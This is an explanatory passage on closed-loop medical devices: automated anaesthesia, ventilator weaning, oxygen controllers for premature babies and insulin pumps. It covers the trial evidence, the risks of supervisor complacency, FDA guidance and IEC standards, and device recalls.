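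A falsely low index could be worse. Muscle relaxants can lower the index even in someone who is awake, because they remove the muscle activity that contributes to it. The controller would then reduce the propofol for a patient who couldn't signal that they were waking up.

An anaesthetist who sees the index jump just as the surgeon switches on an instrument can ignore it. A controller needs a rule for this, such as holding the last infusion rate while the signal is poor. This works for obvious noise but not for ketamine, which can make the index misleading while the signal stays clean. The American Society of Anesthesiologists suggested classifying closed-loop devices partly by how robust their sensors are, in *ASA Provides Recommendations to FDA on Physiologic Closed Loop Control Draft Guidance* (2022). By that measure, a controller that relies on the bispectral index alone would warrant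 closer supervision than one that also checks blood pressure and the other drugs given.

### What the anaesthesia trials measured

Closed-loop control keeps the index closer to its target. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, a review, describes a multicentre randomised trial of 242 patients in which an automated system kept the index within 10 points of the target for considerably longer than manual control. It also describes a comparison by Yang and colleagues in 70 patients having major abdominal surgery. With closed-loop control, patients spent more of the first phase of anaesthesia at an adequate depth and less of the operation too deeply anaesthetised than with target-controlled infusion alone.

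This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the trials assessed the controller by the index it was built to control. A machine that checks the index constantly should control it better than a person who also has to watch the blood pressure, the fluids and the surgeon. If the index is misleading, better control of it may bring no benefit. Patients care more about whether they wake during surgery, how soon they recover and whether their blood pressure stays safe. Mahmoud and Mason list lower drug use, a steadier circulation and faster recovery as advantages that closed-loop systems *may* offer, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

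Researchers have also begun to test the method in young children. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (Hua, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at several Chinese hospitals. Children are a demanding test because the index was developed from adult brain activity.

Another useful measure would be how often the anaesthetist had to override the controller, and why. Time in range can't distinguish a system that keeps the index in range 90% of the time without help from one that does so because an expert corrects it every ten minutes.

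### An expert who is present but not watching

Asking the anaesthetist for help has little downside only while they are paying attention. Someone who has watched a controller work well for months may begin to miss its requests, and the cost rule sets a lower escalation threshold when the supervisor is unreliable. A system that adjusted its threshold this way would ask less often, giving the anaesthetist even less reason to pay attention.

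SEDASYS paused or stopped propofol without waiting for anyone to respond, so an unanswered alarm did less harm. Propofol suits this approach better than insulin does because it wears off within minutes. Pausing works less well during surgery because the patient could wake up.

Several problems can arise when a supervisor has little to do. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices warns of *automation bias*, which it defines as giving greater belief to information from automation without verifying it. *Complacency* is the related habit of checking less because the system usually works. A supervisor may also lose track of the patient's condition and what the controller has been doing, which researchers call a loss of situational awareness. Over time, the supervisor's skills can decline from lack of use.

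These risks are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of them from automated anaesthesia. The FDA names automation bias as a hazard but doesn't estimate how common it is. The trials described above measured how well the controller performed, not how well an anaesthetist could take over after watching it for an hour. The SEDASYS trial lasted less than eight months and used newly trained staff who knew that researchers were recording the results, so it was unlikely to reveal habits that develop over years. The study of responses to alarms would have come closest to measuring vigilance in ordinary use, but the FDA lists both of the studies it ordered as terminated.

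Ward nurses responded more slowly after many nonactionable alarms, but this is only indirect evidence about clinicians who monitor sedation, because the nurses were outside the room and had other patients. Someone whose only job is to watch one sedated patient may stay more alert, or may get bored.

A supervisor would get little practice. Suppose a nurse manages ten SEDASYS patients a day, five days a week. At the rates in the trial, a patient would become too deeply sedated about once every four working days and reach general anaesthesia about once a fortnight. If the FDA's goal of no more than one rescue per 1,000 patients were met, the nurse would see an anaesthesia professional step in at most once every 20 weeks. An anaesthetist, by contrast, manages unconscious patients' breathing every working day.

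For that reason, SEDASYS users had to practise in simulations of five scenarios that covered the main risks of propofol. The FDA accepted the programme but wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether such training can replace hands-on experience. Anaesthetists who supervise closed-loop systems could preserve their skills by controlling the anaesthesia by hand in some operations, although nobody knows how many would be enough.

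## Ventilators and oxygen controllers in intensive care

Patients in intensive care may need a ventilator for days or weeks, so nobody can watch the machine full-time as a nurse watched SEDASYS. Staff check at intervals and rely on alarms in between. Three kinds of closed-loop device work under these conditions. SmartCare/PS reduces the ventilator's support as the patient recovers, INTELLiVENT-ASV runs most of the ventilator's settings, and automated oxygen controllers adjust the oxygen that premature babies breathe.

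### SmartCare/PS

Weaning returns the work of breathing from the ventilator to the patient. It takes up about 40% of all time on a ventilator, according to *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)* (Burns, Meade and colleagues, 2009). During weaning, the ventilator often adds pressure to each breath that the patient starts. SmartCare, made by the German company Dräger, sets the amount of pressure.

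Staff must first decide that the patient is ready. Dräger's *SmartCare PS Instructions for Use Supplement for Evita XL* (2010) requires that the patient be breathing spontaneously, with enough oxygen and stable circulation. Carbon dioxide monitoring and a backup mode that takes over if breathing stops must both be on. Staff also enter the patient's weight, the type of breathing tube and humidifier, and any serious lung or neurological disease.

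Every two to five minutes, SmartCare averages the patient's breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide level at the end of each exhalation. For most adults who weigh 55 kg or more, it treats 15 to 30 breaths a minute, a volume above 300 ml and carbon dioxide below 55 mmHg as normal. The carbon dioxide limit rises to 65 mmHg for patients with chronic obstructive lung disease, who often live with high levels. If a measurement is out of range, SmartCare chooses one of seven other diagnoses, such as "hypoventilation", and adjusts the ventilator's pressure. While breathing stays normal, it gradually lowers the pressure.

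Once the added pressure falls to its minimum, which is 5 to 12 cmH₂O (centimetres of water) depending on the equipment, SmartCare tests whether the patient can manage with so little help. The test lasts between 30 minutes and two hours. If the patient passes, the ventilator displays a recommendation to consider separating the patient from it, and staff decide whether to remove the tube.

This division of work makes sense because removing the tube too early is harder to correct than lowering the pressure too far. SmartCare can raise the pressure again within minutes, but a doctor may have to put the tube back into a patient who is struggling to breathe. The decision to remove the tube also depends on facts that SmartCare doesn't measure, such as swelling in the throat that could close the airway once the tube is out.

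Staff still control the percentage of oxygen in the gas and PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. SmartCare doesn't use blood oxygen, so Dräger recommends a separate pulse oximeter, which can sound an alarm if too little support leaves the patient short of oxygen.

SmartCare pauses while staff suction the airway, then resumes. Changing the ventilation mode or switching off carbon dioxide monitoring interrupts automatic control, and the ventilator continues with the last pressure that SmartCare set. That pressure suited the patient a few minutes earlier, but it no longer adapts if the patient tires, so the backup mode and the ventilator's ordinary alarms become more important. Staff who want a different pressure can change it at any time without turning SmartCare off, and SmartCare continues from the new value. They can also set night hours during which SmartCare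 won't lower the pressure to advance weaning.

### Trials of automated weaning

*Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2015), a Cochrane review, pooled 21 randomised trials with 1,676 participants. Automated systems shortened weaning by 30% on average (95% confidence interval 13% to 45%) and total time on the ventilator by 10% (3% to 16%). These figures are consistent, since if weaning takes up 40% of ventilation time, cutting it by 30% should shorten the total by about 12%. Automated weaning also roughly halved the risk of prolonged ventilation. It had no clear effect on deaths, with a risk ratio of 1.04 (0.83 to 1.31).

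The effect on weaning time varied widely between trials. SmartCare shortened weaning by 28%, while Adaptive Support Ventilation, the older mode on which INTELLiVENT builds, made almost no difference. Trials in surgical patients showed no clear benefit. The 30% reduction is an average on a logarithmic scale. In absolute time, the pooled saving was only about 45 minutes and could be due to chance, although the SmartCare trials alone showed a saving of about 38 hours.

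The results of automated weaning also depend on how well clinicians wean patients without it. Burns and colleagues describe a European trial of 144 patients in which SmartCare cut the median stay in intensive care from 15.5 to 12 days, and an Australian trial of 102 patients in which it didn't shorten weaning.

Taniguchi, Victor and colleagues (2015), in *Smart Care™ versus respiratory physiotherapy–driven manual weaning for critically ill adult patients*, compared SmartCare with physiotherapists at a hospital in São Paulo. They randomised 70 adults who had passed a check of their readiness to wean. Weaning took a median of 60 minutes with physiotherapists and 110 with SmartCare. SmartCare may have been slower partly because it starts its breathing test only when PEEP is 5 cmH₂O or less, and it can't lower PEEP itself. Patients began at a median PEEP of 8. The physiotherapists typically removed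 the tube at 8, while patients on SmartCare had come down to 5. Two patients in each group needed the tube put back, so waiting for a lower PEEP had no visible benefit, but the trial was too small to detect one.

The 50-minute difference is small compared with the total time on the ventilator, which was about four days and didn't differ significantly between the groups. SmartCare probably helps most where skilled staff are scarce, but even there somebody has to act on its recommendation. The São Paulo physiotherapists removed the tube as soon as the message appeared. On a unit where staff waited until the morning round to act on it, the patient could spend several unnecessary hours on the ventilator.

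### INTELLiVENT-ASV

Hamilton Medical's INTELLiVENT-ASV controls much more than SmartCare does. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of its main trial, the system chooses the combination of breathing rate and breath size that moves enough air with the least work. It adjusts the amount of air to keep exhaled carbon dioxide on target and sets inspired oxygen and PEEP from pulse oximeter readings. Staff choose a preset for the patient's condition and can override the system at any time.

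| Preset | Exhaled carbon dioxide (mmHg) | Oxygen saturation | PEEP (cmH₂O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lungs | 35–45 | 92–96% | Typically 5 |
| Acute respiratory distress syndrome | Not listed | 88–94% | Automatic, usually 8–16 |
| Chronically high carbon dioxide | 45–55 | Not listed | Set by staff |
| Brain injury | About 35 | 95–99% | Set by staff |

Staff presumably keep control of PEEP after a brain injury because high pressure in the chest can raise the pressure inside the skull, and a pulse oximeter can't detect that rise.

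When the patient starts to breathe spontaneously, INTELLiVENT can reduce its support. It restores the previous level if breathing weakens or stops, oxygen levels fall, or the circulation becomes unstable. It can also automatically run a breathing test of about 30 minutes, which it ends if the patient fails. Staff still decide whether to remove the tube.

A small randomised study, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, followed 24 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, for 48 hours. Oxygen saturation was in the best zone 78% of the time with the automated mode and 44% with conventional ventilation. Staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments with the automated mode, compared with 17. But the automated mode gave slightly larger breaths, 7.9 ml per kilogram compared with 7.2, and large breaths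 can injure damaged lungs.

The ACTiVE trial tested whether closed-loop ventilation benefits patients. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports that seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomised adults within an hour of starting ventilation. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with death counted as zero.

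| Outcome | INTELLiVENT (602 patients) | Conventional ventilation (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment, such as turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. INTELLiVENT did score better on ventilation quality, a measure of how often the settings and readings were in favourable zones, but The Bottom Line notes that only 13% of patients had enough data to assess it.

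The comparison group had unusually good care. Staff followed a lung-protection protocol and checked at least three times a day whether patients could move to a lighter form of support. INTELLiVENT might make more of a difference on a unit with fewer or less experienced staff, although ACTiVE provides no direct evidence of that. The researchers also had to exclude about a fifth of the randomised patients because they couldn't get written consent, but the proportion was similar in both groups.

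### Oxygen for premature babies

Babies born very early often have sudden drops in blood oxygen. Repeated drops can contribute to death and disability, while too much oxygen can damage the eyes and lungs. A nurse who raises the oxygen supply during a drop has to come back soon to lower it, or the baby's blood oxygen will rise too high.

An automated controller raises and lowers a baby's inspired oxygen in response to pulse oximeter readings. *Automatic Oxygen Control (SPOC) in Preterm Infants* (2018), a trial registration, describes three revisions to one such algorithm. It now uses the average inspired oxygen over the previous five minutes as a baseline, returns to that baseline faster after a drop in blood oxygen, and waits longer before going below it. For example, if a baby has averaged 30% oxygen and the controller raises it to 45% during a pause in breathing, the controller quickly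 returns to 30% when breathing resumes. It then waits before going lower, because a further cut could make the baby's blood oxygen drop again.

The third revision lets staff set a maximum oxygen concentration. If the baby needs more than this, saturation stays low, the ordinary alarm sounds and a person has to decide what to do. Staff also choose the target range and remain responsible for the rest of the baby's breathing support. The controller shouldn't give less oxygen than the 21% in ordinary air. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to plan how the algorithm will respond when the sensor's signal is poor or missing, which can happen when the baby moves.

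These controllers do their immediate task well. The review *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room* describes a trial in which 34 babies each spent 24 hours under manual control and 24 hours with automatic control added. Adding automatic control raised the median time in the target range from 61.4% to 71.2%, and staff made fewer manual adjustments.

Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, report the much larger FiO2-C trial, which tested whether such improvements prevent death and serious complications. They randomised 1,082 babies born before 28 weeks, in 32 units in China and Europe, to routine manual control with or without an automatic controller. The main outcome, death or any of three serious complications affecting the bowel, lungs or eyes, occurred in 39% of babies with automatic control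 and 41% of those without. In each group, 9% died.

The trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The researchers stopped it early because of poor recruitment, with fewer than half of the 2,340 babies planned in the protocol, *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)*. The odds ratio was 0.90 (97.5% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24). Given the control group's rate of 41%, that interval corresponds to a true rate of roughly 31% to 47% with automatic control.

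There is less evidence on later disability. The 2026 results don't include the trial's second main outcome, death or neurodevelopmental impairment at two years. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* cites a single-unit study that found no significant difference in development at two years between children treated before and after the unit introduced automatic control.

Franz and colleagues conclude that long-term use to reduce staff workload might be considered safe. They also report four serious software incidents, none of which appeared to harm a baby, and recommend testing algorithms before routine use.

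### Why more time in range may not help patients

Two trials in adults suggest why better control may not improve outcomes. Critical Care Reviews summarises SAVE-O2 AI, a 2026 trial of 300 hospital patients who needed extra oxygen but not a ventilator, about a quarter of whom were in intensive care. An automatic controller kept blood oxygen saturation between 90% and 96% for 85% of the time, compared with 63% under manual control, but the trial found no clear benefit for respiratory failure, length of stay or survival.

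Most of that gain came from avoiding excess oxygen. Time above 96% saturation fell from 29.1% to 9.2%, while time below 88%, which is usually more dangerous, fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%. A minute at 97% and a minute at 80% reduce time in range equally, so the measure can improve a great deal without much change in risk.

Time in range can also fall while patients become safer. *Automated control of inspired oxygen* (2026) reports a trial of 195 ventilated trauma and surgery patients with a narrow oxygen saturation target of 92% to 96%. Patients spent a median of 30.1% of the time in range with automatic control and 36.8% with manual control, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance. But saturation fell below 88% at some point in 22% of patients with automatic control, compared with 38% of those with manual control.

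SAVE-O2 AI also shows that the reading a device controls is a poor test of how well the device works, as with the bispectral index in the anaesthesia trials. Each patient wore two oximeters, one belonging to the device and one to the hospital. Automatic control increased time in range by 28 percentage points on the device's sensor but by only 14 on the hospital's.

### How good control can hide deterioration

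Suppose a ventilated patient with pneumonia needs 40% oxygen at midnight to keep saturation at 94%. As the infection spreads, the controller raises the oxygen by ten percentage points an hour. At 4 a.m. the patient is breathing 80% oxygen and saturation is still 94%, so the saturation alarm hasn't sounded. But the ratio of saturation to the fraction of inspired oxygen, a rough measure of how well the lungs are working, has halved from 94/0.4 = 235 to 94/0.8 = 118.

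At 6 a.m. the controller reaches 100% oxygen. If the lungs get any worse, saturation will fall and the alarm will sound, but nobody will be able to raise the oxygen further. If the oxygen had stayed at 40%, saturation would have started to fall soon after midnight, when staff could still have raised the oxygen much further. The patient is better off with the controller than with hours of low saturation, but staff have lost their early warning.

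Staff also lose a less obvious warning. The FDA guidance points out that without automatic control, they might notice a patient getting worse because they have to keep changing the dose. In the 24-patient study of INTELLiVENT, staff made 17 manual adjustments in 48 hours without the system, or about one every three hours, and two with it, or about one a day. Automatic control saves work, but each manual adjustment was also a chance to notice whether the patient was getting better or worse. Complacency would make the problem worse, but even an attentive nurse could miss the change if the central monitor shows only saturation.

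SmartCare can also hide fatigue in a patient's breathing muscles. If the muscles tire, SmartCare adds pressure, so the breathing rate may stay in the normal range while the patient does less and less of the work of breathing.

It isn't clear how often such delays cause harm. Severe lack of oxygen was, if anything, less common with INTELLiVENT in ACTiVE, but staff in that trial assessed patients for removal of the tube at least three times a day, so they had regular opportunities to notice a decline. In SAVE-O2 AI, respiratory failure occurred in 14 of 152 patients with automatic control and 11 of 148 without it, too few to show a difference. A better test would measure how long staff take to recognise that a patient is getting worse.

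### Alerts based on the controller's effort

The FDA guidance recommends showing staff how much treatment the device is giving and has already given, with alarms where necessary. It also recommends a warning when the device approaches its safe limits, for example when the delivery rate stays at the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The MiniMed pumps give this kind of alert when they reach their time limit at maximum insulin delivery.

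An alert based only on that example would come too late for the patient with pneumonia, because the controller keeps reaching its target until it can add no more oxygen. Staff need to know much earlier that it is delivering more and more oxygen. The table applies illustrative alert rules to the same night.

| Alert rule | When it sounds | Inspired oxygen at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation below 88% | After 6:00 | 100% |
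| Oxygen at 90% or more | 5:00 | 90% |
| Oxygen at 60% or more for 30 minutes | 2:30 | 65% |
| Oxygen up by 15 points within two hours | 1:30 | 55% |

The last rule, which triggers an alarm when the oxygen rises by 15 points in two hours, is the fastest here but would miss a slower decline. If the oxygen rose by three points an hour, it would reach 100% by the following evening without triggering that rule. The 60% rule would trigger an alarm shortly after 7 a.m. A device could use both rules, but it would produce more alarms. Some would be unnecessary, because a patient may need extra oxygen for a few minutes after suctioning or a change of position. Requiring the increase to last, as the 60% rule does, would prevent many of these.

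Effort alerts can also reveal a faulty reading. In SAVE-O2 AI, a poor oximeter signal led the controller to raise one sleeping patient's oxygen to 15 litres a minute, the device's maximum, and the patient then had a nosebleed. A second oximeter could have exposed that error, but it wouldn't help the patient with pneumonia, whose saturation really is 94%. An alert about rising oxygen could catch both problems, but someone would have to check the patient and the sensor to find out which one had occurred.

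The alert has to cover every setting the device can adjust to reach its target. INTELLiVENT can raise PEEP as well as oxygen. If it raised PEEP from 8 to 14 and oxygen only from 40% to 50%, an alert that tracked oxygen alone could fail to sound while the lungs got much worse.

The WEAN study's protocol for SmartCare already included a rule of this kind. Staff could move a patient to another form of ventilation if the total pressure during a breath reached 35 cmH₂O, the maximum the study allowed, at least three times within an hour despite treatment such as suctioning. The rule didn't require abnormal oxygen or carbon dioxide readings, so staff could identify a patient in trouble while the controller was still keeping those readings normal.

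## What regulators require, and what recalls have shown

Alerts based on the controller's effort are one of the safeguards in the FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices. The FDA held a public workshop on the subject in 2015 and published a draft in 2021. The final version advises companies on designing and testing a device before they apply to sell it, and covers anaesthesia machines, ventilators and insulin systems.

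The FDA guidance is not binding. "Should" in it means "recommended", and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance also sets no numerical thresholds, so each company has to choose its own and justify them. The 21% minimum for an oxygen controller appears only as an example of a limit.

### Design duties in the guidance

| Stage | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Starting | Make sure the algorithm has enough information about the patient to begin |
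| Treating | Consider limits on the rate of delivery, the total over time and how fast the rate can change |
| Falling back | Detect unsafe conditions and leave the user free to take over |
| Handing over | Explain why the mode changed, how much treatment the patient has had and how to fix the problem |
| Resuming | Ask the user what treatment they gave in the meantime |
| Logging | Record mode switches, adjustments, user inputs and clinicians' interventions |
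| Testing | Show that users can respond and do what the fallback mode requires of them |

The limits on treatment work together. For example, a pump limited to 0.5 units of insulin every five minutes can still give 6 units in an hour, most of them before the first dose has had its full effect. A limit on total insulin, including insulin that has yet to act, prevents this buildup. A limit on the rate of change keeps the device from swinging between too much treatment and too little.

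The question about treatment given by hand matters for the same reason. If an anaesthetist injects propofol while automatic control is off, a controller that restarts without a record of that dose will underestimate how much drug is in the patient's body.

The FDA also recommends that designers of fallback modes allow for the user's reaction time, but it doesn't specify how slow a reaction to plan for. On the children's ward described earlier, a fallback that stayed safe for ten minutes would have covered the typical response, even after many nonactionable alarms, but not the slowest quarter of responses, which took at least 58 minutes.

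If a device's instructions rely on the user to notice danger and step in, the company should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. Test participants should get the same training as real users. SEDASYS fell short on this point when the FDA first refused it. The guidance also suggests letting trainees experience complacency and failed alerts in practice sessions.

Such tests are limited because people in a simulation expect something to go wrong. The FDA acknowledges that errors caused by automation may be unpredictable until people use the device in real conditions. It therefore recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults. A log of interventions would also provide the count of overrides that the anaesthesia trials lacked.

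The FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks companies to discuss such designs with the agency and to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. This leaves a gap in guidance for the designs that are hardest to inspect. An engineer can read a rule such as "request a check after four hours at maximum delivery" and work out when it will apply, but a learned rule may have no readable form.

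Even a readable rule can be unsafe in a new setting. The guidance gives the example of a dosing table that researchers tested with hourly adjustments. If a device applies the same table more often, the company should consider whether this changes the risk to the patient.

### The standards behind it

The FDA refers companies to standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for much of the detail. IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of closed-loop controllers, including fallback modes, logging and the analysis of disturbances. It also defines common terms for describing how a controller responds.

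For example, suppose an oxygen controller is raising a baby's saturation from 84% to a target of 92%. The *settling time* is how long saturation takes to reach the target and stay close to it. The *overshoot* is how far saturation rises past the target on the way, and the *steady-state deviation* is any gap that remains afterwards. The company specifies acceptable values and shows that the device meets them, even in the worst conditions it can foresee. It should also show that the values are safe for patients, because a device can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the values were badly chosen.

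IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarm systems in medical electrical equipment. Under this standard, any alert that a company relies on to control a risk counts as an alarm condition, so the company can't avoid testing an important warning by calling it a reminder. The FDA recommends both standards but accepts equivalent methods.

### Binding rules for insulin controllers

Insulin controllers must also meet a binding regulation. In July 2019, Tandem asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ as a new type of device. New types start in class III, the most strictly regulated class. That December, the FDA moved Control-IQ to class II on condition that it met a list of "special controls". The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added these controls to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356.

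Other companies can now sell a similar controller by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a process called 510(k) clearance. They must still meet the special controls, which include clinical data, a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely, and a log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.

The company must document how treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns. It must also test that the system correctly handles and records anything important that happens during the gap, such as a blocked tube. Reconnecting can be as risky as losing the connection. Suppose the controller orders 1 unit of insulin and the connection drops before the pump confirms delivery. If the controller repeats the order after reconnecting, the wearer may get 2 units, and if it assumes the first order succeeded, the wearer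 may get none. A safe design would check the pump's delivery record before dosing again. The regulation doesn't prescribe that solution, but it requires the controller to store each command and any confirmation.

No clause explicitly addresses "unsafe commands". The closest requires the controller to keep operating safely when data fall outside the specified bounds, such as an impossible glucose value. A bounds check won't catch a reading of 70 mg/dL when the true value is 200, because 70 is within any sensible bounds. Other clauses reduce the risk of unsafe commands less directly. The company must show that it has controlled every hazard it identified, and the controller may normally connect only to sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use.

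The special controls also contain no dosing limits or alarm times. Many of them require evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so the agency's reviewers decide the standard of proof.

### How Insulet changed an alert

A recent clearance shows how much evidence a company may need to change one of these rules. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a new version of the algorithm for Insulet's Omnipod 5, an insulin pump worn on the skin without tubing. Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric* reproduces the FDA's summary of the decision.

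| | Earlier version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the upper or lower delivery limit before an alert | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| What happens next | The user leaves automatic mode | The user can stay in automatic mode after acknowledging the alert |
| Lowest glucose target | 110 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL |

According to Close Concerns' *Insulet launches enhanced Omnipod 5 algorithm with 100 mg/dL target*, the pump now continues automatic delivery and prompts users to check their glucose, instead of handing control over to them.

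Insulet tested the software and simulated 125 "digital twins", computer models built from clinical data, but ran no new clinical study. The simulation compared the twins at the new target with real users at 110 mg/dL. The twins spent 65.9% of the time in range and 32.3% above it, compared with 63.4% and 35.1% for the users. That leaves about 1.8% of the time below range for the twins and 1.5% for the users, a difference of roughly four minutes a day. Comparing simulated people with real ones mixes the effect of the new target with any error in the simulation.

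The simulation supported the lower target but not the longer wait before an alert. Insulet wrote in its summary, which Innolitics reproduces, that it changed the alert to improve the user experience. The software tests could show that the alert appears at two hours, but not how many blocked pumps or false readings would continue through the extra hour.

The change may still be an improvement. Many people gave up on the 670G partly because it kept handing back control, and a user who stays in automatic mode may be safer than one who has to dose by hand. But the published case for the change includes no estimate of the harm with or without it. The FDA has also allowed very different waits at maximum delivery, from Insulet's original one hour to four hours on the 670G and seven on the MiniMed Flex. Each algorithm has its own maximum, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they suggest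 there is no agreed standard.

Companies can get some changes authorised in advance. When the FDA cleared Medtronic's SmartGuard algorithm for further uses in February 2026, it also approved a plan for connecting the software to additional devices, according to another summary reproduced by Innolitics. Medtronic can make the changes covered by the plan without a new application, but it would still need one for any other change that could significantly affect safety.

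### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. Abbott found the fault, which came from one of several production lines, through internal testing. The recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already expired or been used.

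If a sensor reads 70 mg/dL when glucose is actually 200, the wearer may eat something and delay the next insulin dose, which pushes glucose higher. A pump that relies on the sensor would also cut insulin. The high-glucose alarm can't warn the wearer because it uses the same false reading. A low-glucose alarm may sound instead, and following it would make the problem worse.

The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. It advises people to use a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. That is a weak safeguard, because high glucose can take hours to cause noticeable symptoms, and the sensors are meant to replace most fingersticks. The 670G's calibrations were a burden, but each one compared the sensor with an independent measurement, and that check is lost when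 routine fingersticks are removed.

A time limit at minimum delivery would catch some of these errors. The Omnipod 5 would issue an alert if a low reading kept insulin at its lower limit, though now after two hours instead of one. With a smaller error, such as a reading of 120 when glucose is 220, the pump may not reach either limit, and the wearer would get too little insulin without any warning. The FDA guidance cautions that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may not be accurate enough to control treatment.

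Abbott had recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors in July 2024 for the opposite fault, falsely high readings. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* reports two injuries and no deaths from that fault. Abbott had found it in only a small number of sensors, so the low count isn't evidence that falsely high readings are safer than falsely low ones.

### Speakers that failed

In 2025, Dexcom recalled handheld receivers that display glucose readings from a sensor and sound an alert when glucose is dangerously high or low. According to the FDA's recall database, defective foam or an assembly error could make the speaker in some receivers lose contact with the circuit board. An affected receiver could still display correct readings and trigger the alert at the right time, but make no sound.

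MedTech Dive (2025) reports that the recall covered more than 700,000 receivers worldwide. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* lists at least 56 injuries and no deaths.

A sleeping user can't tell a broken speaker from a night without alarms. Dexcom asked people to test the speaker each time they charged the receiver, but warned that it could pass and still fail later. Someone who charges the receiver every two days would discover a failure after a day on average, and so might unknowingly spend a night without a working alarm. The chance of a timely response that night (r in the cost rule) would be close to zero.

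A second route for the alert would reduce this risk. If nobody acknowledged the alert on the receiver, the system could send it to a relative's phone. The system wouldn't need to distinguish a failed speaker from a user who slept through the sound, because the remedy is the same.

A broken speaker is less dangerous in a pump that suspends insulin when glucose is low, because the pump doesn't need anyone to hear an alarm before it acts. The same pump would still need a working alarm for a blocked tube, which only a person can replace.

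### An app that drained the pump

The 2024 Tandem recall involved a phone app that displays information from the pump and, on some phones, lets the user order a bolus, but doesn't calculate insulin doses. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, a fault made the app crash, and the iPhone's operating system then relaunched it. As this cycle repeated, the app communicated with the pump so much that it could drain the pump's battery. The pump then shut down and, without power, couldn't enter a fallback mode. Insulin delivery stopped, which can lead to ketoacidosis.

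The pump's low-battery alert could still warn users, and the FDA told them in its notice to start charging at the first alert. But low-battery alerts are usually routine, and someone used to having plenty of time after one might reasonably leave the pump until morning, not knowing that the battery was draining faster than usual. The phone was also an unreliable backup, because the app passes on pump alerts only while it is open or running in the background (Tandem Diabetes Care, 2024). The crashes that drained the battery could therefore stop the phone from repeating the warning.

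The special controls require tests of lost connections, but here the app and pump were communicating too much. A test that repeatedly crashed the app overnight and tracked the pump's battery might have revealed the fault.

The first repair didn't fully work. In March 2024, Tandem asked users to install version 2.7.1, but in August it acknowledged in its *Urgent Medical Device Correction Update* (2024) that batteries might still be draining. Version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August, six months after the release of the faulty app. By mid-April, the FDA had counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths.

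The Abbott and Dexcom faults arose in manufacturing and Tandem's in an app release, so clinical trials of the original designs couldn't have revealed them. The FDA guidance partly addresses this by recommending that companies watch for changes to parts from other suppliers and review recalls of any device they build into their own. None of the faults was in a dosing algorithm, so these recalls can't show how often dosing algorithms fail.

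### Why reports can't give rates

It is tempting to divide the reported injuries by the number of devices. The result shows why this is a mistake.

| Recall | Devices | Reported harm | Reports per 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott sensors, US only | About 3 million | 57 severe events | 2 |
| Dexcom receivers, worldwide | Over 700,000 | At least 56 injuries | 8 |
| Tandem app, US | 85,863 | 224 injuries | 261 |

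By this calculation, the Tandem app was more than 100 times as dangerous as the Abbott sensors. Yet Abbott had received reports of seven deaths worldwide, and nobody had reported a death linked to the app.

The sensor and receiver counts aren't comparable. Many of the sensors on Abbott's list may have worked properly, and many had never been used. A sensor also lasts for days, while a person may rely on the same receiver for years. A fair comparison would need the number of hours people spent using faulty devices, which none of the notices includes.

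The numerators are just as unreliable. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the agency's public adverse-event reports to calculate rates, track them over time or compare devices. People don't report every event, some reports are inaccurate, and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. If users report half the injuries from one device and a tenth of those from another, 50 reports about each could mean 100 injuries from the first and 500 from the second.

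A failed alert is probably easier to miss than a pump that stops working, because a person who wakes up unwell after a night of low glucose may not realise that an alarm should have sounded. Publicity can also bring in reports of older injuries. Abbott's worldwide count of severe events was 736 when it announced the recall, and the FDA's later notice listed 860 serious injuries. The counts don't show how many of the added injuries happened after the announcement.

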